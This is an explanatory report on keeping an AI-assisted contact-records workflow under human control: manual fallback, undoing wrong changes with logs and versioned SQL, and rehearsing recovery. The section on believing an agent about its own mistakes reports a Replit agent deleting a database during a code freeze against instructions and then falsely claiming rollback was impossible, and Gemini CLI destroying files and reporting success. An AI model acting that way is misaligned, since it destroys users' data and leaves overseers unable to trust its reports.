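The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients' ages and sexes also changed, although the drop in detection remained after adjustment for both. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

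Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found before the software arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. A cause that affected every examination, such as workload, would explain this lower rate at least as well as a loss of unaided skill.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job. They say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

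*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before the AI arrived and 30.0% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI's removal.

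Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas their trial measured performance after the AI had been removed. If the Polish effect is real, it may fade once people have worked without AI for a while. An unexpected stoppage is closer to the Polish situation, because reviewers must work without AI the day after using it. The first days by hand could therefore be the worst, which matters if the stoppage lasts only three days.

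Reading a letter is a different skill from spotting a polyp, so neither study can give a figure for contact records. The organisation can measure its own by having each reviewer do ten items by hand every week without seeing the AI's proposals. At the normal speed this takes each reviewer an hour, which they have time for. It keeps them in practice and provides a current time per item and error rate for the backlog calculation.

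### What hospitals have learned from downtime

Hospitals have long experience of working without their electronic records. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2017) searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event during downtime. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*, 46% of the 76 reports indicated that staff had not followed downtime procedures or had none. Nearly half of the 76 concerned laboratory orders and results.

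Seventy-six reports is a small number, but it includes only events that somebody reported and linked to downtime. An outage that staff handle well may not produce a safety report, so the 46% does not mean that procedures fail in nearly half of all outages. The figures still show that a written procedure can be missing or ignored when people need it. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) states in its introduction that most hospitals are not adequately prepared, but this is background to the study, not one of its findings.

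One intensive care unit in London lost time during an unplanned eight-hour outage even though it had a plan for its own records. Staff could open an offline chart on any networked computer, and designated backup computers could print the chart if the whole network failed. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that staff switched to paper and continued the service. But the network failed only in places and the hospital had no general plan, so it took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault. Contact staff could face similar confusion if corrections stop arriving, because the model, the queue or the database may have failed. Their instructions should begin with a quick way to tell which, since a database failure also makes the contact file and the web form unavailable.

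Another hospital planned a 90-minute shutdown and provided separate emergency programs for looking up records and writing prescriptions. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that 260 people used the lookup program and that staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. The shutdown began at two in the morning and everyone had advance notice, so these results are weak evidence of how well the programs would work during a sudden failure on a busy weekday.

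Physicians interviewed at two Norwegian hospitals for *No paper, but the same routines* found short outages hectic but reported no resulting problems for patients. They had experience with paper records, an advantage that staff hired after the switch to electronic records would lack. Similarly, new contact reviewers may never have corrected a record without an AI proposal to start from.

The US government's guide *Contingency Planning* (2024) gives hospitals a checklist for planned and unplanned outages. The series it belongs to recommends reviewing recovery plans every year and keeping paper forms ready to replace key functions, according to the Texas Medical Association's summary, *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime*. A hospital outage is usually worse than losing the AI step in a contact file, because the records themselves become unavailable. But contact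 staff also need written instructions they can reach during the failure and a list of letters not yet dealt with.

### Proving 72 hours without AI

Under one proposal from the AI safety field, an organisation would have to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed error limits. It would measure how long people take to regain safe control, how many errors they make, and how many staff have taken part in a drill with the AI switched off. Operators would have authority to switch the AI off when its inputs are corrupt, the process nears a safety limit, or something seems wrong. The AI would return first in an advisory role, while people kept running the process and compared its advice with their own decisions.

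The proposal's main example is a hypothetical chemical plant where operators switch off an AI system that has helped run a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes longer, and one junior operator has only seen manual operation in training slides. Nobody has yet measured this kind of skill loss across the chemical industry, so the example shows what a test might find but isn't evidence that plants would fail one.

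A test of this kind is better than a plan that only says staff will switch to manual work, because the organisation can fail the test. There is no special reason for choosing 72 hours, for which the nearest office equivalent is three working days. A suitable length depends on how long an outage might last and how soon the delays would do harm. The organisation also has to decide what counts as running. If the contact team had to finish all 200 items each day, two reviewers would fail on the first day. If they had to handle urgent items the same day and end the test with no more than 250 items waiting, they could pass with 240. Adding the one-minute check by a colleague would leave about 290 waiting, and they would fail.

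## How applied changes are undone

Stopping the AI step doesn't correct the wrong addresses already in the contact file. Suppose somebody scans a box of old letters into the folder that the AI step reads, and the scanner stamps each page with that day's date. For a week, the AI step proposes addresses that people left years ago. Each one matches a letter that looks new, so the reviewers approve nearly all of them, and the apply step writes 950 to the contact file. On Friday evening a supplier complains, and the operators stop the AI step and take the old letters out of the folder. By then, staff have used the web form to edit 30 of the 950 records. Some of those edits added a phone number, and others replaced a wrong address after the contact called.

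The operators want to restore the earlier addresses without losing the 30 edits. Correcting 950 records by hand, at six minutes each, would take 95 staff-hours, or nearly eight days' work for both reviewers.

### When exact restoration is possible

Waghmare and Sufi, whose registry rates AI agents' tools from "no effect" to "irreversible", set three requirements for restoring something exactly. A version history, or a copy made beforehand, must contain the full prior state. Whoever carries out the rollback must already have permission to write that state back, without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

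The apply step can undo the change to contact 1042 because the log holds the Leeds address and the step has permission to write it. After a wrong deletion, the log might hold the whole record, but if the apply step has no permission to create contacts, an administrator would have to restore it. The log can't be used to reverse effects on outsiders, such as a letter already sent to York.

Waghmare and Sufi's five classes depend on how many of these requirements hold and what is possible when they don't.

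| Class | Criterion | Example from the contact file | Suggested rule for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading contact 1042 | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Replacing Leeds with York, with Leeds saved and no letter sent | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Adding a contact by mistake and deleting it, which leaves a gap in the contact numbers | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
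| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Merging two contacts without recording which invoices moved | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Posting bank details to the wrong address | Never act alone |

An action takes the class of its most serious effect, so an address correction that automatically triggers a letter is no longer R1. In a propose-only workflow, a person approves every change, so the classes are more useful for deciding what has to be in place before the apply step runs. An address change counts as R1 only if the apply step has confirmed that it saved the old address. When Waghmare and Sufi made the saving step fail for four test files, their test program withheld the edit each time.

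People can easily rate an action as more reversible than it is. Sufi reviewed 31 tools the registry had classed as restorable and agreed with that class for only one. He rated 15 as compensable, ten as hard to recover from and five as irreversible. He was mostly approving ratings an AI system had proposed, so some of the 30 may deserve the original class. But many of the differences came from questions anyone classifying an action has to answer, such as who may perform the recovery and whether outsiders have noticed the change.

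Sent messages are harder to classify. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction is probably enough for a letter that only confirms a new address, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's bank details to a stranger. Since the apply step can usually detect that a letter went out but not how sensitive it was, "irreversible" is the better default.

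### Restoring a whole copy

A snapshot is a copy of a whole file or database at one moment. To recover with one, operators need a snapshot taken before the fault and time to load it. They don't need a log of individual changes, so a snapshot is the natural remedy when somebody has deleted the database or nobody knows which records are wrong.

Restoring last Sunday's copy of the contact file would remove all 950 wrong addresses. It would also remove the 30 staff edits and the week's work on the other 39,050 contacts, and it would bring back any contacts deleted at their own request. The operators could instead load the copy into a separate database and take only the 950 records from it. This would leave the other contacts unchanged but still lose the 30 edits.

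Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edits to four small text files. In some trials, another writer changed the file after the agent's edit and before the undo. The results were the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
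| Someone edits a different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, as the agent left it, and as it is now. If a later edit is in a different part of the file, the program can remove the agent's edit and keep the later one. If the two edits overlap, a person has to decide.

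In all eight trials with a later edit, restoring the whole copy reproduced the original file exactly but erased the later edit. An operator who checked only that the contact file matched Sunday's copy would therefore report success. The check also has to confirm that legitimate later edits are still there. The files were invented and the edits came one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone saves an edit during the rollback.

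A snapshot of the database includes the log and the proposal queue, so restoring the whole database erases the past week's log and the prior values it held. Proposals that were approved but not yet applied on Sunday are marked "approved" again. The contacts' version numbers also revert, so the version check passes and the apply step writes those proposals a second time. Last week's letters may also return to the mailing program's list and be sent again. The operators should therefore stop the apply step and the mailing program before the restore, save the current log and the list of sent letters elsewhere, and reconcile them with the restored database afterwards.

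Snapshots don't help if the failure that damages the data also destroys them, as when PocketOS's newest backups appeared to vanish with the volume that held them. A replica, a second database that copies every change from the first, protects against a broken disk but can't replace a backup, because it receives the 950 wrong addresses within seconds. Clean backups can also expire before anyone finds the fault. If the organisation keeps nightly copies for 14 days and finds the fault after 20, every remaining copy contains some wrong addresses. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends secure, read-only backups as a fallback. For the contact file, at least one copy should be in an account that neither the AI step nor the apply step can reach.

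Companies now sell snapshots specifically for undoing AI agents' mistakes. IT Brew reports that the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 for files, databases, configurations and code repositories that its product already monitors. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's control are harder to undo.

### Reversing each change from its saved value

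The log allows changes to be undone more precisely. For each applied proposal, it lists the contact's number, the old and new addresses, and the record's version after the change. When the apply step changed contact 1042's address from Leeds to York, the record went from version 7 to version 8. If it is still at version 8, nobody has edited it since, and the apply step can safely restore Leeds. If a colleague has since added a phone number, the record is at version 9 and needs to be checked before the address is restored.

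The operators first list the 950 proposal numbers in a table called `suspects`, which they can fill from the log because each entry links to the letter behind it. They then run a dry run of the rollback that only reads:

```sql
SELECT l.contact_id,
       l.old_address AS address_to_restore,
       c.address     AS address_now,
       CASE WHEN c.version = l.version_after
            THEN 'restore'
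            ELSE 'send to a person'
       END AS plan
FROM suspects AS s
JOIN change_log AS l ON l.proposal_id = s.proposal_id
LEFT JOIN contacts AS c ON c.id = l.contact_id
ORDER BY plan, l.contact_id;
```

The result lists 920 contacts marked "restore" and 30 marked "send to a person". A contact that someone has since deleted would also go to a person, because it no longer has a version to compare. The two groups should add up to 950. If the total is lower, some changes have no log entry, and the operators need another source for the prior values. If 600 contacts are marked for a person, an overnight job has probably updated the records without changing anything that matters, and somebody should look into that before staff start reviewing them by hand.

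The real reversal repeats the version check as part of the update:

```sql
BEGIN;

WITH restored AS (
  UPDATE contacts AS c
  SET address = l.old_address
  FROM change_log AS l
  JOIN suspects AS s ON s.proposal_id = l.proposal_id
  WHERE c.id = l.contact_id
    AND c.version = l.version_after
  RETURNING l.proposal_id, c.id, l.old_address,
            l.new_address, c.version
)
INSERT INTO change_log
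  (contact_id, old_address, new_address, version_after, reverses)
SELECT id, new_address, old_address, version, proposal_id
FROM restored;

COMMIT;
```

The first part restores the 920 addresses. The second adds 920 entries to the log, with the old and new addresses swapped because the reversal replaces York with Leeds. The column `reverses` links each entry to the proposal it undoes, and a person must still handle any of the 950 proposals without such an entry. If a colleague edits one more of the 920 contacts between the dry run and the reversal, the database restores 919 and leaves 31 unchanged. Running the reversal twice does no harm, because the first run gives each restored record a new version and the second run then changes nothing.

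Operators can do a second, more realistic dry run by replacing `COMMIT` with `ROLLBACK`. This can show that an old address breaks a newer rule, such as one requiring a postcode. A single such address would make PostgreSQL reject the whole reversal, so the operators would have to set it aside and run the rest again.

Waghmare and Sufi tried the same kind of update on SQLite. The tool they tested committed each change before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` had no transaction to cancel. A reverse update using the saved value worked, even when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the reverse update matched nothing and left the newer value in place. They ran each case on only two invented datasets, but the outcome follows from the reverse update's condition.

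As with new proposals, the version check misses edits made by an import that has switched off the version trigger. Adding the condition `c.address = l.new_address` prevents the undo from overwriting an address edited this way.

People then review the remaining 30 records by hand, which takes three hours at six minutes each, compared with 95 hours for all 950. Each case should show the old address, the address the apply step wrote, the current record and who edited it. The reviewer keeps the current address if a contact phoned in to change it, but restores the old one if a colleague only added a phone number, leaving the number in place.

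A program could handle the phone numbers by merging field by field. If 18 of the 30 edits had left the address alone, the program would restore 938 addresses and leave 12 for people. This would save less than two hours, and it could go wrong where the later edit depends on the faulty one. For example, a colleague who saw a faulty York address may have assigned the contact to the Yorkshire sales team. If the program then restored an old address in Cornwall, the contact would still be assigned to the Yorkshire team. At this volume, sending all 30 to people is probably worth the time.

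### Changes that depend on each other

Operators have to undo repeated changes to one record in reverse order. Suppose the AI step changed a contact's address on Monday and again on Thursday, taking both new addresses from old letters. The previous address saved before Thursday's change is then Monday's wrong one. In the reversal above, only Thursday's change matches the current version, so the database would restore that wrong address and record this as a success. For contacts with more than one suspect change, operators need to check the latest version but restore the value saved before the earliest faulty change.

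Other records may also depend on the change. Reversing a merge of two duplicate contacts requires every field of the removed contact and a list of the invoices that the apply step moved to the remaining one. An invoice that staff created after the merge could belong to either contact, and the prior state doesn't show which because the invoice didn't exist then.

Undoing the creation of a record can destroy later work too. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, an agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo command dropped the table. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other writer's row was gone. A guard that checked for later rows first prevented the deletion. If the apply step adds a contact by mistake and staff attach an invoice to it, deleting the contact may also delete the invoice, because administrators often set up databases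 to remove dependent records automatically. It is safer to set the database to block the deletion so that a person can move the invoice.

### Version history

The log covers only changes made by the apply step. If the database itself saves the old record at each edit, the resulting version history can also help undo changes that bypassed the proposal queue. This history takes more storage than the log and keeps old personal details, so the organisation has to set a retention period. If a fault is discovered after that period, the old record is no longer available to restore. The history also stops recording changes if an administrator switches off the mechanism that saves it.

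Operators have to decide which version of each contact to restore, because the history doesn't identify it. For most of the 950 contacts, it is the previous version. Staff have since edited 30 of them, and going back one version on those would remove the staff edit and leave the wrong address in place.

Waghmare and Sufi saw an undo remove the wrong commit in Git, a program that keeps the history of a set of files as a series of commits. An agent made a commit, and then a contributor made another. Going back by one commit removed the contributor's from the history and kept the agent's, though the contributor's file was still on disk. Operators should therefore find the version by its link to the faulty proposal rather than by counting back from the latest.

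The same experiments exposed a gap in the registry's documented undo procedure for commits, a soft reset. After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, it restored the files and the history but lost the markers that tell Git a merge is pending. Git may then record the user's next commit as an ordinary change instead of a merge. Other commands might recover the markers, but the researchers tried only the documented one. They had classed the commit tool as restorable, and they discovered this exception only by testing the undo on a commit made during a merge.

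### Compensation in reverse order

When a change has had effects outside the database, restoring the record is only part of the work. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a way to handle a long piece of work that no single database transaction can cover. The designer splits it into steps, each of which commits separately, and pairs every step *T* with a compensating step *C*. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the full set as

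*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

If a step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the completed ones, starting with the most recent. Operators can use the same order if all the steps succeeded but the work later turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the organisation writes to each contact to confirm a new address.

| Step | What it does | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Changes the address from Leeds to York | *C*₁: restores Leeds |
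| *T*₂ | Reissues unpaid invoices with the York address | *C*₂: cancels them and issues new ones |
| *T*₃ | Sends a confirmation letter to York | *C*₃: sends a correction to York |

If the mailing program takes addresses from the contact file, *C*₃ has to run while the record still says York. If *C*₁ restored Leeds first, the correction would go to Leeds, where nobody received the wrong letter. *C*₂ may have the opposite problem, because the new invoices need the Leeds address, which *C*₁ hasn't restored yet. The designer can avoid both problems by giving each step the address it needs instead of letting it look up the current one. Strict reverse order is a sound default for steps that build on each other, but somebody has to check each pair of steps.

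Compensation can also fail partway. In Pan's example, a refund program charges the card a second time because the first refund timed out. Each compensating step therefore needs the same protection against repeats as the step it undoes.

Chang and Geng apply the saga to groups of AI agents that plan together. Their example is a travel booking in which the flight falls through but the hotel reservation stays active because no agent connects the two. SagaLLM records which operations depend on which, so it can compensate only the affected ones. Programmers write the compensating steps of a traditional saga in advance, whereas SagaLLM has a language model write them and a separate agent check them, which is more flexible when the steps vary from task to task. The contact file has only a few kinds of change, so staff can write and test the compensation for each in advance.

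*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair cloud computing systems. One agent makes the repairs and records each change on a stack. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo agent follows fixed steps to reverse the changes, starting with the most recent. STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. An apply step could similarly mark a duplicate contact as inactive instead of removing it.

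STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by measuring how badly the system is doing before and after:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

STRATUS keeps a repair if severity stays the same or falls, and otherwise undoes it. In one illustration, an agent installs a faulty software image, which raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that severity after a completed repair or undo never exceeds its starting level. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

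The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. Neither assumption is safe for the contact file, because staff edit records all day and an undo cannot recall letters already sent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for external interactions. The contact file also has no equivalent of the severity score. A crashed server triggers an alert within seconds, but the 950 wrong addresses went unnoticed until a supplier complained.

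Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be unwanted, no planning method can avoid the burden of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means designers can reduce that burden only by changing the tools or postponing the steps that are hard to reverse. Suppose the apply step wrote 190 of the 950 addresses each day from Monday to Friday, and every change led to a letter. If letters go out the same day, all 950 have left by Friday evening. If they wait two working days, the 380 from Thursday and Friday are still unsent that evening, and the operators can cancel them. The other 570 need corrections. The delay does little harm for confirmations, although letters with a deadline may have to go sooner.

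### Whether to believe an agent about its own mistakes

In 2025, a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the database.

Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the company fixed the problem by having the agent search Replit's documentation. This should stop the agent from denying that a restore feature exists. Somebody still has to restore last night's backup to find out whether it is intact, because the documentation can't confirm that.

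An agent can also wrongly believe that everything is fine. Vanlightly describes how a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent thought it had succeeded. It then moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When it found the original folder empty, it reported that this stage was complete. When asked to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. The account rests on a post that the user later deleted, but it explains why Vanlightly wants recovery to happen outside the agent. An agent that has misunderstood the state of the system will plan the repair from the same misunderstanding.

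The rollback of the 950 addresses avoids this because it doesn't involve the model. The prior values come from the log, the database checks the versions, and people decide the doubtful cases. The AI step could help the operators draft the SQL, but someone else should do the dry run and count the results.

### How well rollback works in systems for AI agents

Of the 435 works in their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues counted 127 that covered updating an agent's stored information, 88 that covered auditing it, and only 27 with any rollback mechanism. They explain that an agent has to record, at the time it acts, which information led to the action. Otherwise nobody can later trace a bad record to the decisions that relied on it. In the contact workflow, each log entry records this by linking to its letter, and the operators couldn't have picked out the 950 without those links.

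Some newer systems return an agent to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's working files and conversation at each decision, so the agent can go back and try another approach with a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this option finished more often than agents that carried on from the failure or started again. AgentRewind restores files only in the agent's working folder and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it couldn't restore a contact file on a separate database server.

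Before an agent acts, the program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches a hand-written list of actions and their inverses for a sequence that would reverse the action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues stress that finding a sequence doesn't prove that recovery will succeed. With the check, agents scored better on their tasks in only eight of 18 combinations of AI model and task type, and stronger models often did worse. An apply step can use a simpler version of the idea by refusing any type of change for which nobody has written a reversal.

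Evidence from actual use is discouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports of people using recovery features in 38 coding agents and agent platforms. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 cases, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in one of 27. In one report, an undo command in the coding tool Aider removed the user's own uncommitted work along with a bad edit. Restoring a snapshot would cause the same kind of loss for the 30 contacts. In another report, Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

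These numbers aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people write when something breaks and rarely when an undo works. AI models also did the initial classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. None of the 38 products offered compensating actions for effects in outside systems. Hapuarachchi has an interest in that finding, having helped write one of the research systems that do offer them. But the finding is consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that undoing outside effects is the rarest kind of rollback.

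Logs worked best for undoing changes. They led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and to outright failure in none, because a person could read what the agent had done and repair it.

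## How a rehearsal is designed and run

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the wrong database. GitLab.com ran on a primary database and a secondary one that copied it. Heavy load had broken the copying, and to restart it the engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory. One of them began emptying the primary's instead and stopped a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when staff tried each of the company's several recovery methods.

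| Recovery method | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup to Amazon's storage service | No backup was there, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Secondary database | The engineers had already emptied it |
| Daily disk snapshots at the cloud host | GitLab had switched these on for some file servers but not for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It was usable but almost 24 hours old |
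| Snapshot that an engineer had made by hand | It was usable and about six hours old |

The backup program had emailed its error reports, but the receiving mail server rejected them because GitLab hadn't set up authentication for the messages. The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that day.

Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the automatic messages that projects send to other programs, because GitLab removes them from staging so that tests can't trigger them. Staff had to recover them from a second copy. They also moved the database's counters forward by 100,000 so that new records couldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones. A contact file restored from an old copy needs the same step, or a new supplier could get a contact number already printed on somebody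 else's letters.

GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. It says nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. A single attempt to restore a daily backup would have revealed that none existed. It would also have helped to make one backup fail on purpose and check whether anyone received the alert email.

### Recovery time and recovery point

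Two measurements describe how well a recovery went:

recovery time = time when the system works again − time when it failed

data lost = time of the failure − time of the newest usable copy

At GitLab, the deletion happened at about 23:30 and the restoration finished at about 18:00 the next day, so the recovery time was about 18½ hours. The snapshot dated from 17:20, which was the recovery point (the moment to which staff can restore the data), so the company lost a little over six hours of data.

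Organisations set targets for both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies. Its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines the recovery time objective as the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the work becomes unacceptable. It also defines a maximum tolerable downtime for the work itself. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people may need to catch up after the system returns.

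For example, suppose the operators of the contact file learn at two o'clock that a batch of addresses is wrong, and the next letters go out at four. If six of the records each need six minutes of a person's attention, one reviewer will take 36 minutes, so the database rollback has to finish within 84 minutes.

Wrong addresses don't make the file unavailable, so the organisation also has to decide when to start timing the rollback. If the addresses went in on Monday and a supplier complains on Friday, the file has been wrong for four days, even if the rollback takes only 25 minutes. It is clearer to time the rollback from the complaint and record the four days separately, since faster detection needs different measures, such as more frequent audits.

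The recovery point also depends on the method, so the organisation needs one target for restoring last night's copy and another for reversing changes from the log.

### From a discussion to a full exercise

Another NIST guide, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), distinguishes exercises from tests. An exercise simulates an emergency to check a plan and the people who carry it out, while a test measures whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation.

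| Type | What people do | Example from the contact workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario | The team discusses who would stop the AI step and who could undo a batch |
| Component test | Test one part | An operator restores last night's backup |
| System test | Test a complete system | Staff take a batch through the queue, the apply step and a rollback on a copy |
| Functional exercise | Do their own jobs in a simulated emergency | Reviewers work without the AI step for half a day |
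| Comprehensive test | Test everything the recovery plan depends on | Staff stop the AI step, work by hand, restore the records and restart |

A tabletop exercise is cheap and can still reveal serious gaps. One of Grance and colleagues' sample questions is how operations would move to another site if critical staff were injured and couldn't get there. If the contact team discusses a similar question, it may realise that only one person knows how to run the rollback.

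A tabletop discussion can't measure how long a restore takes. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, lists validating recovery time objectives among the main goals of its tabletop exercises, but participants can only judge whether a target is sensible and whether the planned steps might fit within it. GitLab's engineers could have agreed on a two-hour target without discovering that the restore would take 18 hours on their disks.

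Grance and colleagues recommend training people first, then holding a tabletop exercise, and then a functional exercise. They allow at least a month to plan a tabletop exercise and three to six months for a functional one. Those times suit a large agency, and a team of two reviewers and an administrator can probably prepare in a couple of weeks. Grance and colleagues also suggest combining tests with routine work. If operators build the rehearsal copy by restoring last night's backup, they also test the backup.

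### What to settle before starting

Swanson and colleagues recommend explicit objectives and success criteria for each test. If the organisation decides what counts as a pass only after seeing that reviewers caught 18 of 20 seeded errors, it will be tempted to accept 18 whatever the risk. A written plan for the contact file could specify the following.

| Item | Setting for the contact rehearsal |
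|---|---|
| Scope | Read-only boundary, review, work by hand, a batch failure and a rollback, but no correction letters |
| Data copy | Last night's backup, restored to a separate server that can't reach the mail or payment systems |
| Versions | The live versions of the model, prompt, permissions and apply step, with no changes until the rehearsal ends |
| Injected faults | Two seeded errors a day for ten working days, a lost connection, six later edits and an absent administrator |
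| Pass criteria | A number or a yes-or-no condition for each part |
| Stop conditions | A test write reaches the live file, the copy sends a letter, an urgent item waits more than an hour, or a real emergency begins |
| Observers | Two people who record times and actions but don't help |
| Evidence | Database messages, hashes, logs, the list of seeded errors, version numbers and the observers' notes |

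The plan should name the exact model version. If the version is given only as "latest", the hosting company could replace the model halfway through the rehearsal, and nobody would know which version produced which proposals. The copy's permissions also have to match the live ones.

Grance and colleagues say that experts who help design a test shouldn't take part in it, because they know what is coming. They can observe instead. An observer who sees a colleague stuck on a missing password will want to help, but the delay is part of the result. If the observer steps in, the notes should record it.

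During the exercise, the organisers deliver new problems as messages, following a script that gives each message's time, sender, recipient, wording and means of delivery. Grance and colleagues give the example of a vehicle carrying backup tapes that is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. They recommend a short scenario, because people given a long one tend to argue about its details.

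Any member of the test team should be able to stop a test that threatens people's safety, the organisation's data or its ability to operate. The reviewers should have the same power in the contact rehearsal, because they are the most likely to notice an urgent letter waiting.

The evidence should go into a folder that participants can't edit. Otherwise someone could alter an awkward log entry before the results are reviewed, perhaps only to fix what looks like a typo.

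### A rehearsal for the contact records

Suppose the contact workflow has been running for several months, and the organisation now rehearses its controls. All the results below are invented.

The review test takes ten working days. Each day, the operators add two seeded errors to the normal queue. A check in the apply step stops any errors that the reviewers miss from reaching the contact file. The reviewers catch 18 of the 20. An organisation that hasn't launched its workflow could run this test with last month's letters and a copy of the file.

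On the eleventh day, a script uses the AI step's credentials to attempt ten kinds of write on the copy, from updating a contact to marking a proposal as approved. The database refuses all ten, and the hashes show that no record has changed. The read with the same credentials and the update with the apply step's credentials both succeed, as they should.

At nine o'clock, the exercise director cuts the AI step's connection to the model. The reviewers notice that new proposals have stopped, follow their instructions for an outage and start on the letters. They have 360 productive minutes between them that morning, enough for 60 items at six minutes each, and they finish 58. The other two need a phone call to a supplier who doesn't answer, so the reviewers put them on the waiting list.

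This part uses real letters and the live file, because it is ordinary work done by ordinary means. It also causes little disruption. About 100 items arrive in the morning and another 100 in the afternoon, so 142 remain after the reviewers finish their 58. Once the AI step is running again, reviewing proposals for those 142 takes about 142 of the afternoon's 360 minutes, although the two that need a phone call may take longer.

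In the afternoon, the operators give the apply step a batch of 200 approved changes to make on the copy. A tester cuts the database connection after 120. The operators restart the batch, and when it finishes, the log has exactly one entry for each of the 200 proposals.

Testers posing as colleagues then edit six of the 200 contacts. At two o'clock, the director tells the operators that they must undo the whole batch because it came from old letters. A second message says that the database administrator, who wrote the rollback script, is on a flight until the next day, so her deputy has to do the rollback from the written instructions.

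The deputy's dry run works, but the database rejects the actual reversal because only the administrator's account has permission to run it. Nobody had noticed because the administrator had always run the script herself. The director records a failure and ends this part of the rehearsal.

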